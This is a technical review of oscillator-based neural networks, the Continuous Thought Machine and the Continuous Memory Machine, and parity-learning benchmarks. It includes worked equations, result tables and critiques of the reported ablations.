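The networks described so far store information in how active each neuron is. In an oscillator network, each unit moves round a cycle, and its phase is the angle that gives its place in that cycle. Two oscillators synchronise, or phase-lock, when the difference between their phases stays constant. In the Continuous Thought Machine, "synchronisation" instead refers to a weighted sum of products of two neurons' activities.

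### Two oscillators and phase locking

Most of this work starts from a model by the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto. Oscillator i has a natural frequency ω_i, the speed at which it would turn on its own, and the other oscillators speed it up or slow it down:

dθ_i/dt = ω_i + Σ_j J_ij sin(θ_j − θ_i)

A positive coupling J_ij pulls the phase θ_i towards θ_j, and a negative one pushes it away. If there are only two oscillators and each pulls on the other with strength K/2, subtracting their equations gives the rule for the phase difference φ:

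dφ/dt = Δω − K sin φ

where Δω is the gap between their natural frequencies. Take frequencies of 1 and 2 radians per time unit and K = 2. The phase difference stops changing when sin φ = ½, which happens at 30° and at 150°. The first point is attracting and the second repels, so the pair settles with the faster oscillator 30° ahead and both turning at 1.5.

The sine never exceeds 1, so the pair can lock only if the frequency gap is at most K. With K = 2 and a gap of 2.1, φ grows forever, although its rate of growth falls to 0.1 each time it passes 90°, much like a state slowing near one of Sussillo and Barak's ghosts. Locked oscillators can still differ in phase. *Complexified Synchrony* (2024) points out that the difference reaches zero only if the natural frequencies are equal or the coupling is infinitely strong.

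*Hydrodynamic synchronization of flagellar oscillators* (2015) compares φ to the position of a particle sliding through thick fluid on a wavy slope of height −Δω φ − K cos φ. The particle comes to rest in a dip if the slope has one. If Δω is zero, the slope is level on average, and its height is an energy that falls until φ reaches 0. With a frequency gap, the height drops by 2πΔω each time φ completes a cycle and the oscillators return to the same state. The same state then has many heights, so the height is no longer an energy in the usual sense.

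The same reasoning works for many oscillators. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks*, survey the use of such networks as computers and start from the energy

E = −½ Σ_i Σ_j J_ij cos(θ_j − θ_i)

If all natural frequencies are equal and J_ij = J_ji, the phases in Kuramoto's equation follow gradient descent on E. The minimum of E may not give every pair of oscillators its lowest possible energy. For example, three oscillators that repel one another with J = −1 cannot all be half a cycle apart, so they settle 120° apart with a total energy of −1.5 instead of −3.

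Complete synchrony is usually useless for computing. King, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Dynamical Systems as Scalable and Efficient Physical Neural Networks*, simulated a Kuramoto network that classifies handwritten digits with 98.88% accuracy. The image sets the starting phases, and the network scores each digit by adding up the phases of one group of oscillators. The usual measure of synchrony, which is 1 when all phases agree and close to 0 when they are random, settled at about 0.61. If it reached 1, all the groups would have the same total and the network could not distinguish the digits.

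### One update of AKOrN

*Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, 2024) builds the idea into modern image and puzzle networks. Each neuron, called an AKOrN, is a unit vector x_i with N components. When N = 2, the vector is a point on a circle and its angle is its phase. Most of the results below use N = 4, where the vector is a direction in four-dimensional space and "phase" is only an analogy.

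Each update first adds up the influences on the oscillator:

y_i = c_i + Σ_j J_ij x_j

Here c_i is the conditioning input, computed from the image or puzzle, and the J_ij are matrices, which come from a convolution or from attention. The network then removes the part of y_i that points along x_i, because that part could only change the vector's length. This step is the projection. Next it adds a rotation Ω_i x_i, which plays the part of the natural frequency, takes a step of learned length γ in the resulting direction, and rescales the vector to length 1:

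x_i ← normalise( x_i + γ (Ω_i x_i + Proj(y_i)) )

Suppose x_i = (1, 0), y_i = (0.5, 1), γ = 0.5 and there is no rotation. The projection leaves (0, 1), the step produces (1, 0.5), and rescaling gives (0.89, 0.45). The oscillator turns by 27° towards y_i, which lies at 63°.

After a fixed number of updates, a readout forms weighted sums of the oscillators and keeps only the length of each sum. If two oscillators each have a weight of 1, their sum has length 2 when they are aligned, 1.93 when they are 30° apart and 0 when they are opposite. Turning both by the same angle does not change the length. These lengths, sometimes passed through another small network, become either the conditioning input for the next block or the final answer.

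### When the energy must fall

AKOrN's energy is

E = −½ Σ_i Σ_j x_iᵀ J_ij x_j − Σ_i c_iᵀ x_i

Miyato and colleagues prove that the network's energy cannot rise if the couplings are symmetric scalars (J_ij = J_ji), all oscillators share the same rotation Ω, and that rotation leaves every c_i fixed (Ωc_i = 0). *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons* (2025) argues that requiring a shared Ω restricts oscillators in many dimensions much less than requiring a shared frequency restricts oscillators on a circle.

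In two dimensions, every nonzero rotation moves every direction, so a network with both rotation and input breaks the condition on c_i, and the proof doesn't cover it. For example, an oscillator with a rotation speed of 1 and an input of strength 2 comes to rest at 30° to the input, because its angle follows the same equation as the pair above. If it starts at 0°, its energy rises from −2 to −1.73.

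Asymmetric couplings cause a different failure. If the first oscillator is attracted to the second with strength 1 and the second is repelled by the first with strength 1, the second moves away as fast as the first approaches. Both keep turning forever, while E stays at zero because it depends only on the sum of the two couplings.

The proof also concerns the differential equation, whereas AKOrN takes finite steps. With a coupling of 1 and a step size of γ = 4, two oscillators that start 30° apart swing past each other in one step and end up 97° apart, which raises the energy from −0.87 to 0.12.

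The trained networks do not meet the conditions. Miyato and colleagues left the couplings asymmetric because this worked better on every task they tried. In the attention version, the couplings also change at every step, and they say it is unclear whether E is then a proper energy. E does tend to fall in practice, but this is an observation about particular trained networks.

The attention layer in *Kuramoto Attention* (2026) has the same difficulty. The paper shows that the layer's update is exactly a Kuramoto step as long as the attention weights stay fixed. Researchers can keep the symmetry for simpler tasks. *A Constrained Kuramoto Gradient-Flow System Can Perform High-Accuracy Finite-Time Inference* (2026) classifies images of digits and clothing with 2,656 symmetric couplings, a number consistent with 64 hidden and 10 output oscillators.

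### Finding objects

In binding by phase, units that respond to the same object should align, so that alignment marks what belongs together. Miyato and colleagues tested whether AKOrN can separate objects without labels. They trained it to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image, then grouped the output features of the image patches into a preset number of clusters. The table shows how well the clusters match the true objects, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. The baseline repeats an attention layer as AKOrN does, but has no oscillators. Slot Attention is an older method that reserves a separate vector for each object.

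| Images | Repeated attention | AKOrN | AKOrN, finer feature map | Slot Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrominoes | 85.8 | 88.6 | 93.1 | 99.5 |
| dSprites | 68.1 | 78.3 | 87.1 | 91.3 |
| CLEVR | 82.5 | 91.0 | 94.6 | 98.8 |
| CLEVRTex (textured scenes) | 76.3 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 62.4 |

A larger AKOrN scored 88.5 on CLEVRTex, below the 92.9 of the best slot-based method trained from scratch. On PascalVOC photographs, AKOrN's clusters overlapped with the true objects by 50.3%, compared with 44.3% for DINO, a self-supervised transformer.

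The researchers computed these scores by clustering the readout's output, which consists of lengths, rather than the oscillators' directions. The features clearly separate objects, but the scores are not a direct test of binding by phase, in which oscillators on the same object point the same way.

In the ablations, keeping every vector at length 1 seems to matter more than following the exact Kuramoto rule. Removing the projection barely changed the CLEVRTex score (from 80.5 to 79.0), but removing both the projection and the rescaling lowered it to 66.2. The version with N = 2, the closest to Kuramoto's model and the only one with a true phase, scored just 44.6.

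The N = 2 version has one advantage, its resistance to attacks that alter pixels to cause errors. After training on ordinary images only, it classified 51.6% of small photographs correctly under a strong attack of this kind, while the same network with N = 4 scored 0%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses a convolutional AKOrN as the encoder in a system designed to resist such attacks. However, N = 2 fails almost completely at Sudoku, so AKOrN's reported strengths come from different versions of the network.

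### Solving Sudoku

For Sudoku, AKOrN has to learn the rules from 9,000 solved boards with 31 to 42 given digits. Miyato and colleagues tested it on 1,000 similar boards and on 18,000 harder ones with 17 to 34 given digits. A given digit sets the conditioning input and the starting direction of its cell's oscillators, while those in blank cells start in random directions. The couplings come from attention between cells.

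| Model | Similar boards solved | Harder boards solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 8 blocks | 98.6% | 5.2% |
| Repeated attention, 16 steps | 99.7% | 14.1% |
| AKOrN, 16 steps | 99.8% | 16.6% |
| Repeated attention, 32 steps | 95.7% | 34.4% |
| AKOrN, 128 steps | 100% | 51.7% |
| AKOrN, 128 steps, lowest final energy of 100 runs | 100% | 74.0% |
| AKOrN, 128 steps, lowest total energy of 100 runs | 100% | 81.6% |
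| AKOrN, best reported | 100% | 89.5% |
| IRED, an earlier energy-based method | 99.4% | 62.1% |

With the 16 steps used in training, AKOrN's oscillators give almost no advantage over repeated attention. When both networks run for longer, AKOrN keeps improving, while repeated attention starts to fail on the easier boards.

The remaining gains come from restarting AKOrN with different random directions and keeping the answer with the lowest energy. Summing the energy over all steps identifies correct answers better than the final energy alone. The paper gives two different settings for the top score of 89.5%: 128 steps with 4,096 starts, and 512 steps with 1,000 starts. Both require more than 500,000 updates per puzzle, so comparing 51.7% with 34.4% is a fairer measure of what the oscillators contribute than the top score.

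### What the energy and the grouping reveal

The energy counts as a prediction on the four-grade scale because it forecasts which answers are wrong. This is useful because averaging the answers from different starts did not help. But the energy is one number for the whole board, and an observer cannot use it to find out which cell is wrong, which rule the network applied or in what order it filled the blanks.

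Low energy does not make an answer correct, either. Miyato and colleagues trained a version without the rotation term Ω, and it solved 49.6% of the harder boards in single runs, nearly as many as the full model. Choosing its lowest-energy answer from several runs reduced that to 46.8%. Two networks can therefore solve about as many puzzles as each other even when lower energy indicates a correct answer in only one of them. A version with symmetric attention weights, which comes closer to meeting the proof's conditions, solved only 1.4% of the harder boards in 16 steps.

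A natural test is whether cells containing the same digit, such as all the 7s, end up pointing the same way. All given 7s start in the same direction, so part of that pattern exists before the first update. The test would therefore have to compare the final state with the starting one and look only at the cells that began blank. Even a perfect result would give another way to read the finished board, but would not explain how the network arrived at it.

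To find out how AKOrN solves Sudoku, one would have to examine the couplings between its oscillators. It has 128 oscillators for each of the 81 cells, or 10,368 in total, and recomputes its attention at every step. *Selective Synchronization Attention* (2026) stresses that AKOrN still relies on ordinary attention to pass information between tokens, so an explanation would have to cover the attention as well. Blocking attention between cells in the same 3 × 3 box would be an informative experiment. If the network applies the box rule directly through this attention, it should start repeating digits within boxes while rows and columns remain correct. Miyato and colleagues report no such intervention.

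### Sudoku with the rules written in

Porfir, Haverkort and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Sudoku Using Oscillatory Neural Networks*, used a network with no training. Each of the 81 cells is a single oscillator, and the digits 1 to 9 correspond to phases 40° apart. Blank cells in the same row, column or box have a coupling of −1, which pushes their phases apart. Given digits act on blanks in the same way, but blanks do not affect them.

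This is easy to follow in a row with one blank. The nine digit phases are evenly spaced, so their pulls would cancel exactly. A push from the eight digits present is therefore the same as a pull towards the missing one, and the row drives the blank cell's phase θ by

dθ/dt = −sin(θ − θ_missing)

The equation also shows when the method fails. Repulsion within a row only requires the nine phases to balance around the circle. With two blanks, only the two missing digits balance the row, in either order. With three or more blanks, a continuous range of phases balances it, and most of these phases lie between digits. A row that repeats digits, such as 1, 4, 7, 1, 4, 7, 1, 4, 7, can also balance.

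Porfir and colleagues compared their oscillator network with a Hopfield network on seven puzzles at each level of difficulty, with 100 runs for each case. Both solved every puzzle with 5 blanks. With 15 blanks, the oscillator network succeeded over 90% of the time and the Hopfield network 43%. The oscillator network's success rate fell to 58% with 20 blanks and to zero with 35. AKOrN's easier boards have at least 39 blanks and its harder ones 47 to 64, so the oscillator network, whose rules are readable, failed on puzzles with fewer blanks than any in AKOrN's test.

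Readable equations make a network easier to repair. *Graph Coloring Approach to Solving Sudoku with Oscillatory Neural Networks* (Sabo and Todri-Sanial, 2026), from the same laboratory, uses a different repulsion rule, with an extra term that pulls each phase towards one of the allowed digits. Sabo and Todri-Sanial noticed from the equation that a blank cell could still settle on a digit already in its row, so they added another term that pushes equal digits apart. Their network solved every 9 × 9 puzzle with up to a quarter of the cells blank and about half of those with half the cells blank, but none with more than 70% blank. When it failed, its phases tended to stop away from the allowed values, so their distance from those values indicates whether a run has succeeded, as AKOrN's energy does. Unlike in AKOrN, the purpose of every coupling is also known, because Sabo and Todri-Sanial chose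 the couplings themselves.

### Oscillation built in and oscillation that emerges

Other networks use oscillators mainly as memory. Rusch and Mishra's coupled oscillatory recurrent network of 2020 makes each neuron a driven, damped oscillator in order to keep training signals stable over long sequences. *Oscillatory State-Space Models* (2024) simplifies the design in a model called LinOSS, whose units behave like weights on springs:

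d²x/dt² = −a x + b u

The input u pushes the unit, and a sets its frequency, √a. With a = 4, one short push leaves the unit swinging with a period of about 3.14 time units, and without friction it never stops. The equation is linear, as in other state-space layers, so a computer can process a whole sequence in parallel. One version uses a solver that keeps the motion reversible in time, whereas Euler steps would make the swings grow. The paper reports better results than Mamba, LRU and S5, three other state-space models. *Learning to Dissipate Energy in Oscillatory State-Space Models* (2025) extends LinOSS to learn how quickly the swings die away, which determines how long a unit retains past input.

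Each LinOSS unit's equation gives its frequency. But finding oscillations in the network's activity reveals nothing about what it has learned, because its units would also oscillate with random weights. In Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave network, by contrast, no neuron was an oscillator on its own, and the network learned to oscillate because the task required it.

The simplest way to build a travelling wave into a network is to arrange the neurons in a line and have each copy the previous value of the neuron before it. An input then moves along the line one place per step, so a line of 100 neurons stores the last 100 inputs in order, and the position of each input gives its age.

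Oscillators can also produce waves through local coupling alone, without being designed or trained to. Miyato and colleagues ran a 64 × 64 sheet of oscillators with random local couplings, and wavy patterns spread through the part of the sheet that received no input. The Continuous Thought Machine has no built-in oscillators and no built-in line of copying neurons, so a wave in its activity needs another explanation.

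## How the Continuous Thought Machine works

The Continuous Thought Machine runs for many internal ticks on a single still image, which an LSTM can also do. Unlike an LSTM, it gives each neuron a small private network that computes the neuron's activity from that neuron's recent inputs. Its answer comes from products of neurons' activities, added up over the ticks, whereas an LSTM's answer comes from its activities at a single tick. Darlow, Regan and colleagues described the design in a May 2025 technical report and used nearly the same version for photographs, mazes, sorting and several other tasks.

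### One tick, step by step

The ImageNet version has 4,096 neurons. Before the first tick, a convolutional network turns the photograph into a 14 × 14 grid of feature vectors, which stay the same for all 50 ticks.

Each tick begins with an attention query. The network computes it from 2,048 synchronisation values, S_action, which summarise the activity so far:

q(t) = W_in · S_action(t)

Attention compares the query with the 196 feature vectors and produces a weighted average, o(t). The query changes from tick to tick, so the network can draw on different parts of the photograph at different times.

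The synapse model then combines this average with the neurons' current activities z(t):

a(t) = f(z(t), o(t))

This is the step in which neurons act directly on one another. The function f gives each neuron one new input, a_i(t). On ImageNet, f is a feed-forward network with skip connections, whose layers narrow to 16 units and then widen again.

Next, each neuron's private network g_i computes the neuron's activity from its M most recent inputs:

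z_i(t+1) = g_i(a_i(t−M+1), …, a_i(t))

On ImageNet, M is 25 and each private network has one hidden layer of 64 units. In an ordinary network, all neurons apply the same function, such as tanh, to their latest input only. During the first ticks, learned starting values fill the part of the window that has no history yet.

Finally, the network updates its synchronisation values and converts 8,196 of them, S_out, into scores for the 1,000 classes:

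y(t) = W_out · S_out(t)

The Continuous Thought Machine produces an answer at every tick. Its full state includes the 102,400 recent inputs in its neurons' windows and the totals from which it computes synchronisation. A plot of its neurons' 4,096 current activities shows only a small part of that state.

### Synchronisation by hand

The synchronisation of neurons i and j is a weighted sum of the products of their activities:

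S_ij(t) = Σ_s w_s z_i(s) z_j(s) / √(Σ_s w_s), where w_s = e^(−r_ij (t − s))

The sum runs over every tick s up to the present one. Training sets a separate, non-negative decay rate r_ij for each pair of neurons. If the rate is 0, every tick has a weight of 1. If it is about 0.69, the weight halves with each tick into the past, as in this example.

| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of neuron i | 1 | −1 | 1 |
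| Activity of neuron j | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Product | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Weight without decay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight with decay | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

Without decay, the products add up to −1 and the weights to 3, so the synchronisation is −1/√3, or about −0.58. With decay, the weighted products add up to ¼ − ½ − 1 = −1.25 and the weights to 1.75, so the synchronisation is −1.25/√1.75, or about −0.94. It is more negative with decay because the two most recent products, which are both negative, have more influence relative to the oldest.

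The network can compute this without storing every past activity by keeping two totals for each pair, the top and bottom sums in the formula. At every tick it multiplies both by e^(−r), then adds the new product to the first and 1 to the second. With decay, the first total in the example goes from 1 to −0.5 to −1.25. Each pair is a leaky memory with a time constant of 1/r ticks, and a pair without decay keeps all past products at full weight.

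The measure does not subtract each neuron's average activity, so it is not a correlation in the usual statistical sense. If two neurons both stay at 1, their product is 1 at every tick, and without decay their synchronisation after t ticks is t/√t = √t. This grows from 1 at the first tick to about 7.1 at the fiftieth, although neither neuron has changed. Class scores computed from such values also grow, and larger scores make the probabilities more extreme. Part of any rise in certainty over the ticks could therefore come from the formula alone. *Continuous Memory Machines* (Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), which presents a successor to the model, removes the square root from the denominator so that the size of the values no longer depends on the number of ticks.

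### Which pairs the network uses

A model with 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million possible pairs, counting each neuron's pairing with itself. The ImageNet version uses about one in a thousand of them for its output. Darlow and colleagues chose these pairs at random before training and kept them fixed.

The maze network instead computes its output from all 528 pairs among 32 of its 2,048 neurons. A separate group of 32 neurons supplies the attention query. Anyone tracing the network's answer backwards can therefore start from just the 32 output neurons, although the others still influence them through the synapse model.

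Darlow and colleagues deliberately included some pairings of a neuron with itself in the random selection, so that the network could base its answer on current activity if that worked better. For such a pair, a fast decay leaves little more than the square of the latest activity. They write that this requires a very small decay rate, but under their formula it requires a large one. Squaring also loses the sign, so activities of 1 and −1 give the same value.

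### How much information lies in the timing?

According to Sakana AI's *Introducing Continuous Thought Machines*, the model, unlike traditional networks, uses timing information at the level of individual neurons. Darlow and colleagues argue that the precise timing of neural activity is crucial, but their synchronisation formula does not depend on the order of the ticks unless the weights decay.

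If the three ticks in the example happened in reverse order, neuron i would still have activities (1, −1, 1), but neuron j would have (−1, 1, 1). The products would be −1, −1 and 1, which again add up to −1, so the synchronisation without decay would still be −0.58. With decay, it would change from −0.94 to about 0.19.

The same is true of all pairs at once. Let Z be a table of activities with one row per neuron and one column per tick. Without decay, the sums of products for all pairs are the entries of Z Zᵀ. Shuffling the ticks replaces Z with ZP, where P is a permutation matrix, and because P Pᵀ is the identity,

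(ZP)(ZP)ᵀ = Z P Pᵀ Zᵀ = Z Zᵀ

No readout can recover the order of the ticks from these values, because the values are identical for every order.

Decay would make the order of the ticks matter, but the trained networks hardly used it. Darlow and colleagues found meaningful decay in only 3 of the 8,196 output pairs on ImageNet and in about 3% of pairs on mazes. For ImageNet, shuffling the 50 recorded ticks before computing the final scores should therefore make almost no difference, unless those three pairs have unusually large weights in the readout.

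Three per cent of the maze network's 528 output pairs is about 16, and even a few pairs can be important. Training also starts every decay rate at zero, which may partly explain the low numbers. Setting all the decay rates in a trained network to zero and measuring the change in accuracy would directly test how much they matter.

Even with decay, a pair's synchronisation does not depend on which neuron was active first, because the formula multiplies only activities from the same tick. If one neuron is active only at tick 5 and the other only at tick 6, every product is zero, whichever neuron is active first.

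Timing can still matter because each neuron's private network has a separate weight for each position in its window. For example, a neuron with a window of three inputs might compute tanh(newest − oldest). Inputs of 0, 0, 1 then give 0.76, while the order 1, 0, 0 gives −0.76. Other neurons can delay a signal by passing on an input from several ticks earlier.

Delays also let synchronisation depend on which neuron received its input first. Suppose neuron A receives a pulse one tick before neuron B, and A's private network delays the pulse by one tick. Both neurons are then active at the same time, and their product is large. If B receives its pulse first, A's delay leaves the neurons active two ticks apart, and their product is zero. The sum of these products can therefore reflect the order of the inputs even without decay.

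The order of the ticks also affects later activity, as in any recurrent network, because each query and each neuron's inputs depend on earlier ticks. Timing may help shape the activity, but the ImageNet result suggests that the output depends almost entirely on how strongly neurons were active together rather than when.

Darlow and colleagues partly acknowledge this by calling synchronisation "time-independent", which they present as an advantage. They had first tried to read answers from the current activities. These oscillated, which made the outputs unstable, and the network learned to give its answer at exactly the tick on which training scored it. In the conference version of the paper, they add that reading answers from current activity limits the kinds of dynamics the neurons can produce.

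### A loss that scores two ticks

A network that gives 50 answers needs a rule for which of them to train. Darlow and colleagues compute the ordinary classification loss at every tick and average it over two of them:

L = ½ (L(t₁) + L(t₂))

Tick t₁ has the lowest loss, and tick t₂ has the highest certainty. Certainty is 1 minus the ratio of the predicted probabilities' entropy to its maximum possible value. It is 1 if one class has all the probability and 0 if all classes are equally likely. The table shows three ticks on a two-class problem.

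| Tick | Probability of the correct class | Loss | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.53 |

Tick 2 has the lowest loss and tick 3 the highest certainty, so the total loss is (0.22 + 2.30)/2 = 1.26. Training on this example improves the answer at tick 2 and penalises the confident mistake at tick 3. The answer at tick 1 is not included in the loss, but training still changes the activity at tick 1 because that activity affects the later ticks.

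The two ticks can change from one example to the next, so training may use early ticks for an easy photograph and late ticks for a hard one. Darlow and colleagues call this a natural form of adaptive computation. However, the loss does not penalise extra ticks, and the network saves computation only if the user stops it once its certainty passes a chosen threshold. After training, the correct class is unknown, so a user can choose a tick by its certainty but not by its loss.

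The loss does not score most ticks' answers, so training may not have pushed an early answer towards being correct. An incorrect early answer is therefore weak evidence that the network considered one possibility and then rejected it.

### Costs and missing ablations

Darlow and colleagues say the model's main limitation is sequential processing. Each tick depends on the result of the previous one, so a computer cannot run the ticks in parallel. An LSTM has the same restriction but does less computation per tick. On CIFAR-10, with 50 ticks each, a forward pass took about 2.4 times as long for the Continuous Thought Machine as for the LSTM.

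Regan and colleagues measured a similar ratio on another task, with models of about 500,000 parameters. The table gives the average time per sequence step in milliseconds. The transformer is much faster because it processes the whole sequence in parallel.

| Model | Forward pass | Forward and backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| LSTM | 0.147 | 0.548 |
| Continuous Thought Machine | 0.360 | 1.256 |

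The private networks also add parameters. By Darlow and colleagues' formula, those in the ImageNet version have 4,096 × (25 × 64 + 64), or about 6.8 million weights. In their parity experiments, versions with windows of 50 inputs had 6.6 million parameters, compared with 4.9 million for versions with windows of one. The complete model can still be smaller than an LSTM. The maze version had 32.0 million parameters, compared with 42.3 million for a one-layer LSTM with the same number of neurons.

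Judging whether these drawbacks are worthwhile requires knowing what each component contributes. The ablations in the May 2025 report vary only the number of neurons and the number of ticks, both on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Adding neurons raised accuracy up to a point and then lowered it. Darlow and colleagues suggest that the widest networks overfitted or needed longer training. Different numbers of ticks gave similar accuracy, with 50 slightly ahead.

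The evidence on the other components is less systematic. Darlow and colleagues say that the narrowing-and-widening synapse model performed best on all tasks and that learned starting values worked better than zeros, but they give no scores for either comparison. In a task where an agent had to navigate four rooms, networks with a one-layer synapse model consistently did worse than an LSTM, and adding a second layer largely fixed this.

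The technical report is missing three useful experiments: replacing the private networks with a single network that all neurons share, keeping the private networks but computing the answer from current activity, and training the model without decay. Darlow and colleagues tried the second during development but did not report scores. Their comparisons with LSTMs cannot replace these experiments, because an LSTM lacks both the private networks and synchronisation.

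### Adding a long-term memory

Darlow and colleagues also tested what the network can remember after an input has left the windows. They showed it up to four handwritten digits, followed by instructions to add or subtract particular digits modulo 10. Each input lasted ten ticks and the windows covered 30, so the digits had left the windows by the time the answer was due.

All three training runs reached over 96% accuracy with four digits and four operations, while LSTMs with the same number of ticks reached at most 21%. When each input lasted only one tick, the LSTM did better. Darlow and colleagues attribute the network's memory to the organisation and synchronisation of its neurons. The experiment shows that information can outlast the windows, but it doesn't show that synchronisation stores it, because the synapse model also carries information from tick to tick. The task also demands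 little memory, since the network has to store at most four digits.

In October 2026, Regan and colleagues, including several of the original designers, tested the model on harder memory tasks and proposed the Continuous Memory Machine. The new model keeps the windows of recent inputs as a short-term memory and adds a long-term memory, a table of numbers with one row per neuron. The table has 128 columns for copying and sorting tasks.

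At each step, a small transformer treats every column of both memories as a token, so information can pass between the memories in both directions. An extra, empty token lets the transformer ignore both memories. The private networks then compute the neurons' activities from the updated short-term memory. The network then discards that update and keeps the original window, but it carries the updated long-term memory to the next step.

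The researchers compared the two machines on three tasks:

- **Copy:** reproduce a sequence of 100 vectors, each with ten random numbers between −1 and 1.
- **Recall:** after seeing two to six items and then one of them again, give the item that came after it.
- **Sort:** given 20 binary codes with priorities, output the 16 with the lowest priorities in order.

The table shows their errors and those of a transformer and the differentiable neural computer, an older network with addressable external memory. The first row is the error from answering zero on the copy task and giving both bit values equal probability on the other tasks.

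| Model | Copy (squared error) | Recall (cross-entropy) | Sort (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Continuous Thought Machine | 0.31 | 0.032 | about 100 times the next row |
| Continuous Memory Machine | below 0.05 | below 0.001 | 0.0041 |
| Differentiable neural computer | below 0.05 | below 0.001 | 0.014 |
| Transformer | near 0 | 0.00027 | 0.027 |

On the copy task, the original machine did barely better than answering zero every time, so it retained almost nothing useful about the sequence. On the recall task, its error was more than 60 times that of the new machine, but far below that of a model with no information. It can therefore keep most of a short list for a few steps, but its main weakness is storing long sequences.

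The ablations suggest that copy and recall do not require a separate long-term memory. Regan and colleagues lengthened the original machine's windows to have as many slots as the new machine's two memories combined, and this version did well on both tasks. Copy is especially easy for it because each output must equal the input from exactly 100 steps earlier, and a private network with 138 slots can act as a fixed delay.

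Sorting requires the network to compare and rearrange what it has stored, and the complete machine did at least as well on it as every ablated version. When the researchers trained smaller models on lists of 4 to 16 items and tested them on lists of 50, the Continuous Memory Machine got 72.1% of the bits right. The differentiable neural computer got 55.8%, and guessing would get 50%.

A few-shot regression task gives clearer evidence for the long-term memory. The network receives 20 noisy examples of an unfamiliar linear function with 12 inputs and must predict its value at new points. The original machine got 8.8% of predictions close enough to count as correct. Longer windows did not help (8.0%), and combining them with the transformer raised the score to 13.0%. The complete machine scored 30.6%. This is well above the original but about the same as a recurrent transformer with its own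 memory tokens, which scored 30.5%.

Regan and colleagues also replaced the part inherited from the original machine with an LSTM, keeping the long-term memory and transformer. This version did worse on copy, recall and sort, which suggests that the inherited part is useful. But the change removed the windows, private networks and synchronisation together, so the result does not show which of them matters.

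With the additional memory, a forward and backward pass on the copy task took 2.8 milliseconds per step, more than twice as long as for the original machine, and needed about 35 times as much GPU memory.

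## Learning to compute parity

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an odd or an even number of ones. Researchers often write the bits as 1 and −1, with −1 standing for a one, because the parity is then the product of the values, which is 1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. Cumulative parity is the product of the values up to and including each position. For the string (1, −1, −1, 1, −1), the cumulative parities are (1, −1, 1, 1, −1), and the last of them is the parity of the whole string.

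Parity is hard to learn because a partial solution is no better than guessing. A network that uses 63 of 64 random values is right only half the time, because the missing value can reverse the answer. Cumulative parity is easier to learn. The answer at position 3 depends on only three values, so a network can learn the early positions first.

### One bit at a time or all at once

Parity can refer to two different tasks. In one, the bits arrive one at a time, in order, so the network only needs to store one bit, the sign of their product so far. A network that updates in discrete steps can flip this sign in one step, but a continuous-time network needs at least two neurons, because a one-dimensional flow cannot swap 1 and −1.

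In the other task, the whole string is present from the start. The input doesn't specify an order for processing the values, so the network has to learn one, track which values it has used, and detect when it has finished. In 2016 Alex Graves gave this version to recurrent networks that could vary how many steps they took before answering, and added a term to the loss to discourage long computations. Darlow and colleagues cite his work as a precedent for recurrent networks that learn a sequential procedure on data that has no order in time. Graves's networks had to output only the parity of the whole string, so they had no easier early positions to learn from.

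### Thirty-two bits in a stream

In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies in Irregularly-Sampled Time Series*, Lechner and Hasani (2020) tested whether continuous-time networks could compute the parity of a stream of 32 random bits, a task they call bit-stream XOR. They trained each network on 100,000 strings, about 0.002% of all possible strings, so memorising the answers could not help. The networks received an error signal only after the last bit.

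The test has two versions. In the first, the bits are evenly spaced. The second merges consecutive equal bits into one entry with a duration, so 1, 1, 1, 1 becomes a single 1 that lasts four units. The table gives the average test accuracy over five training runs. The last five rows come from "Closed-form continuous-time neural networks" (2022), which introduced the closed-form network (CfC) and repeated the test.

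| Network | Evenly spaced bits | Merged bits with durations |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous-time recurrent network | 50.4% | 50.8% |
| ODE-RNN | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| LSTM with elapsed time as an extra input | 100% | 89.7% |
| GRU-D | 100% | 97.9% |
| ODE-LSTM | 100% | 98.9% |
| Coupled oscillatory recurrent network | 100% | 52.9% |
| Liquid time-constant network | 100% | 49.1% |
| CfC, version closest to the formula | 100% | 85.4% |
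| CfC | 100% | 99.4% |
| CfC with an added gated memory | 100% | 99.7% |

Most scores on evenly spaced bits are close to either 50% or 100%, as expected from a task without partial credit. Averages in between can be misleading. A recurrent network with decaying memory, which the table omits, scored 60.3% with a standard deviation of 19.9. One perfect run and four at chance would give almost exactly those figures.

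Lechner and Hasani stress that all the networks they tested can represent the solution, and that the difficulty lies in training. In a continuous-time network, each solver step multiplies the training signal by a factor that depends on the leak and on the slope of the vector field. After 32 steps, a factor of 0.9 leaves about 3% of the signal, while a factor of 1.1 makes it 21 times larger. The researchers prove that a more accurate solver does not remove the problem, and they argue that the adjoint method does not either. Only a factor of 1 preserves the signal, and a state with this factor does not change unless something writes to it.

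Lechner and Hasani's ODE-LSTM therefore keeps the memory cell of an LSTM, which changes only when an input arrives, and lets a separate output state evolve continuously between inputs. They prove that at the start of training the cell multiplies the error signal by about 0.73 per input, which they describe as near-constant. But after 32 inputs only about 0.00004 of the signal is left, so the theorem does not explain how the network learns to use the first bit. Training has to push the forget gates towards 1, or the user has to start them there, as Lechner and Hasani suggest for longer strings. With a factor of 0.99, 73% of the signal remains after 32 inputs.

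Vanishing gradients also don't fully explain the results on the second version of the test. Merging shortens a random string from 32 entries to about 17 on average, so the training signal has fewer inputs to pass back through, yet the liquid network's score fell from 100% to 49.1%. The score was exactly the same in all five runs, which suggests the network always gave the same answer.

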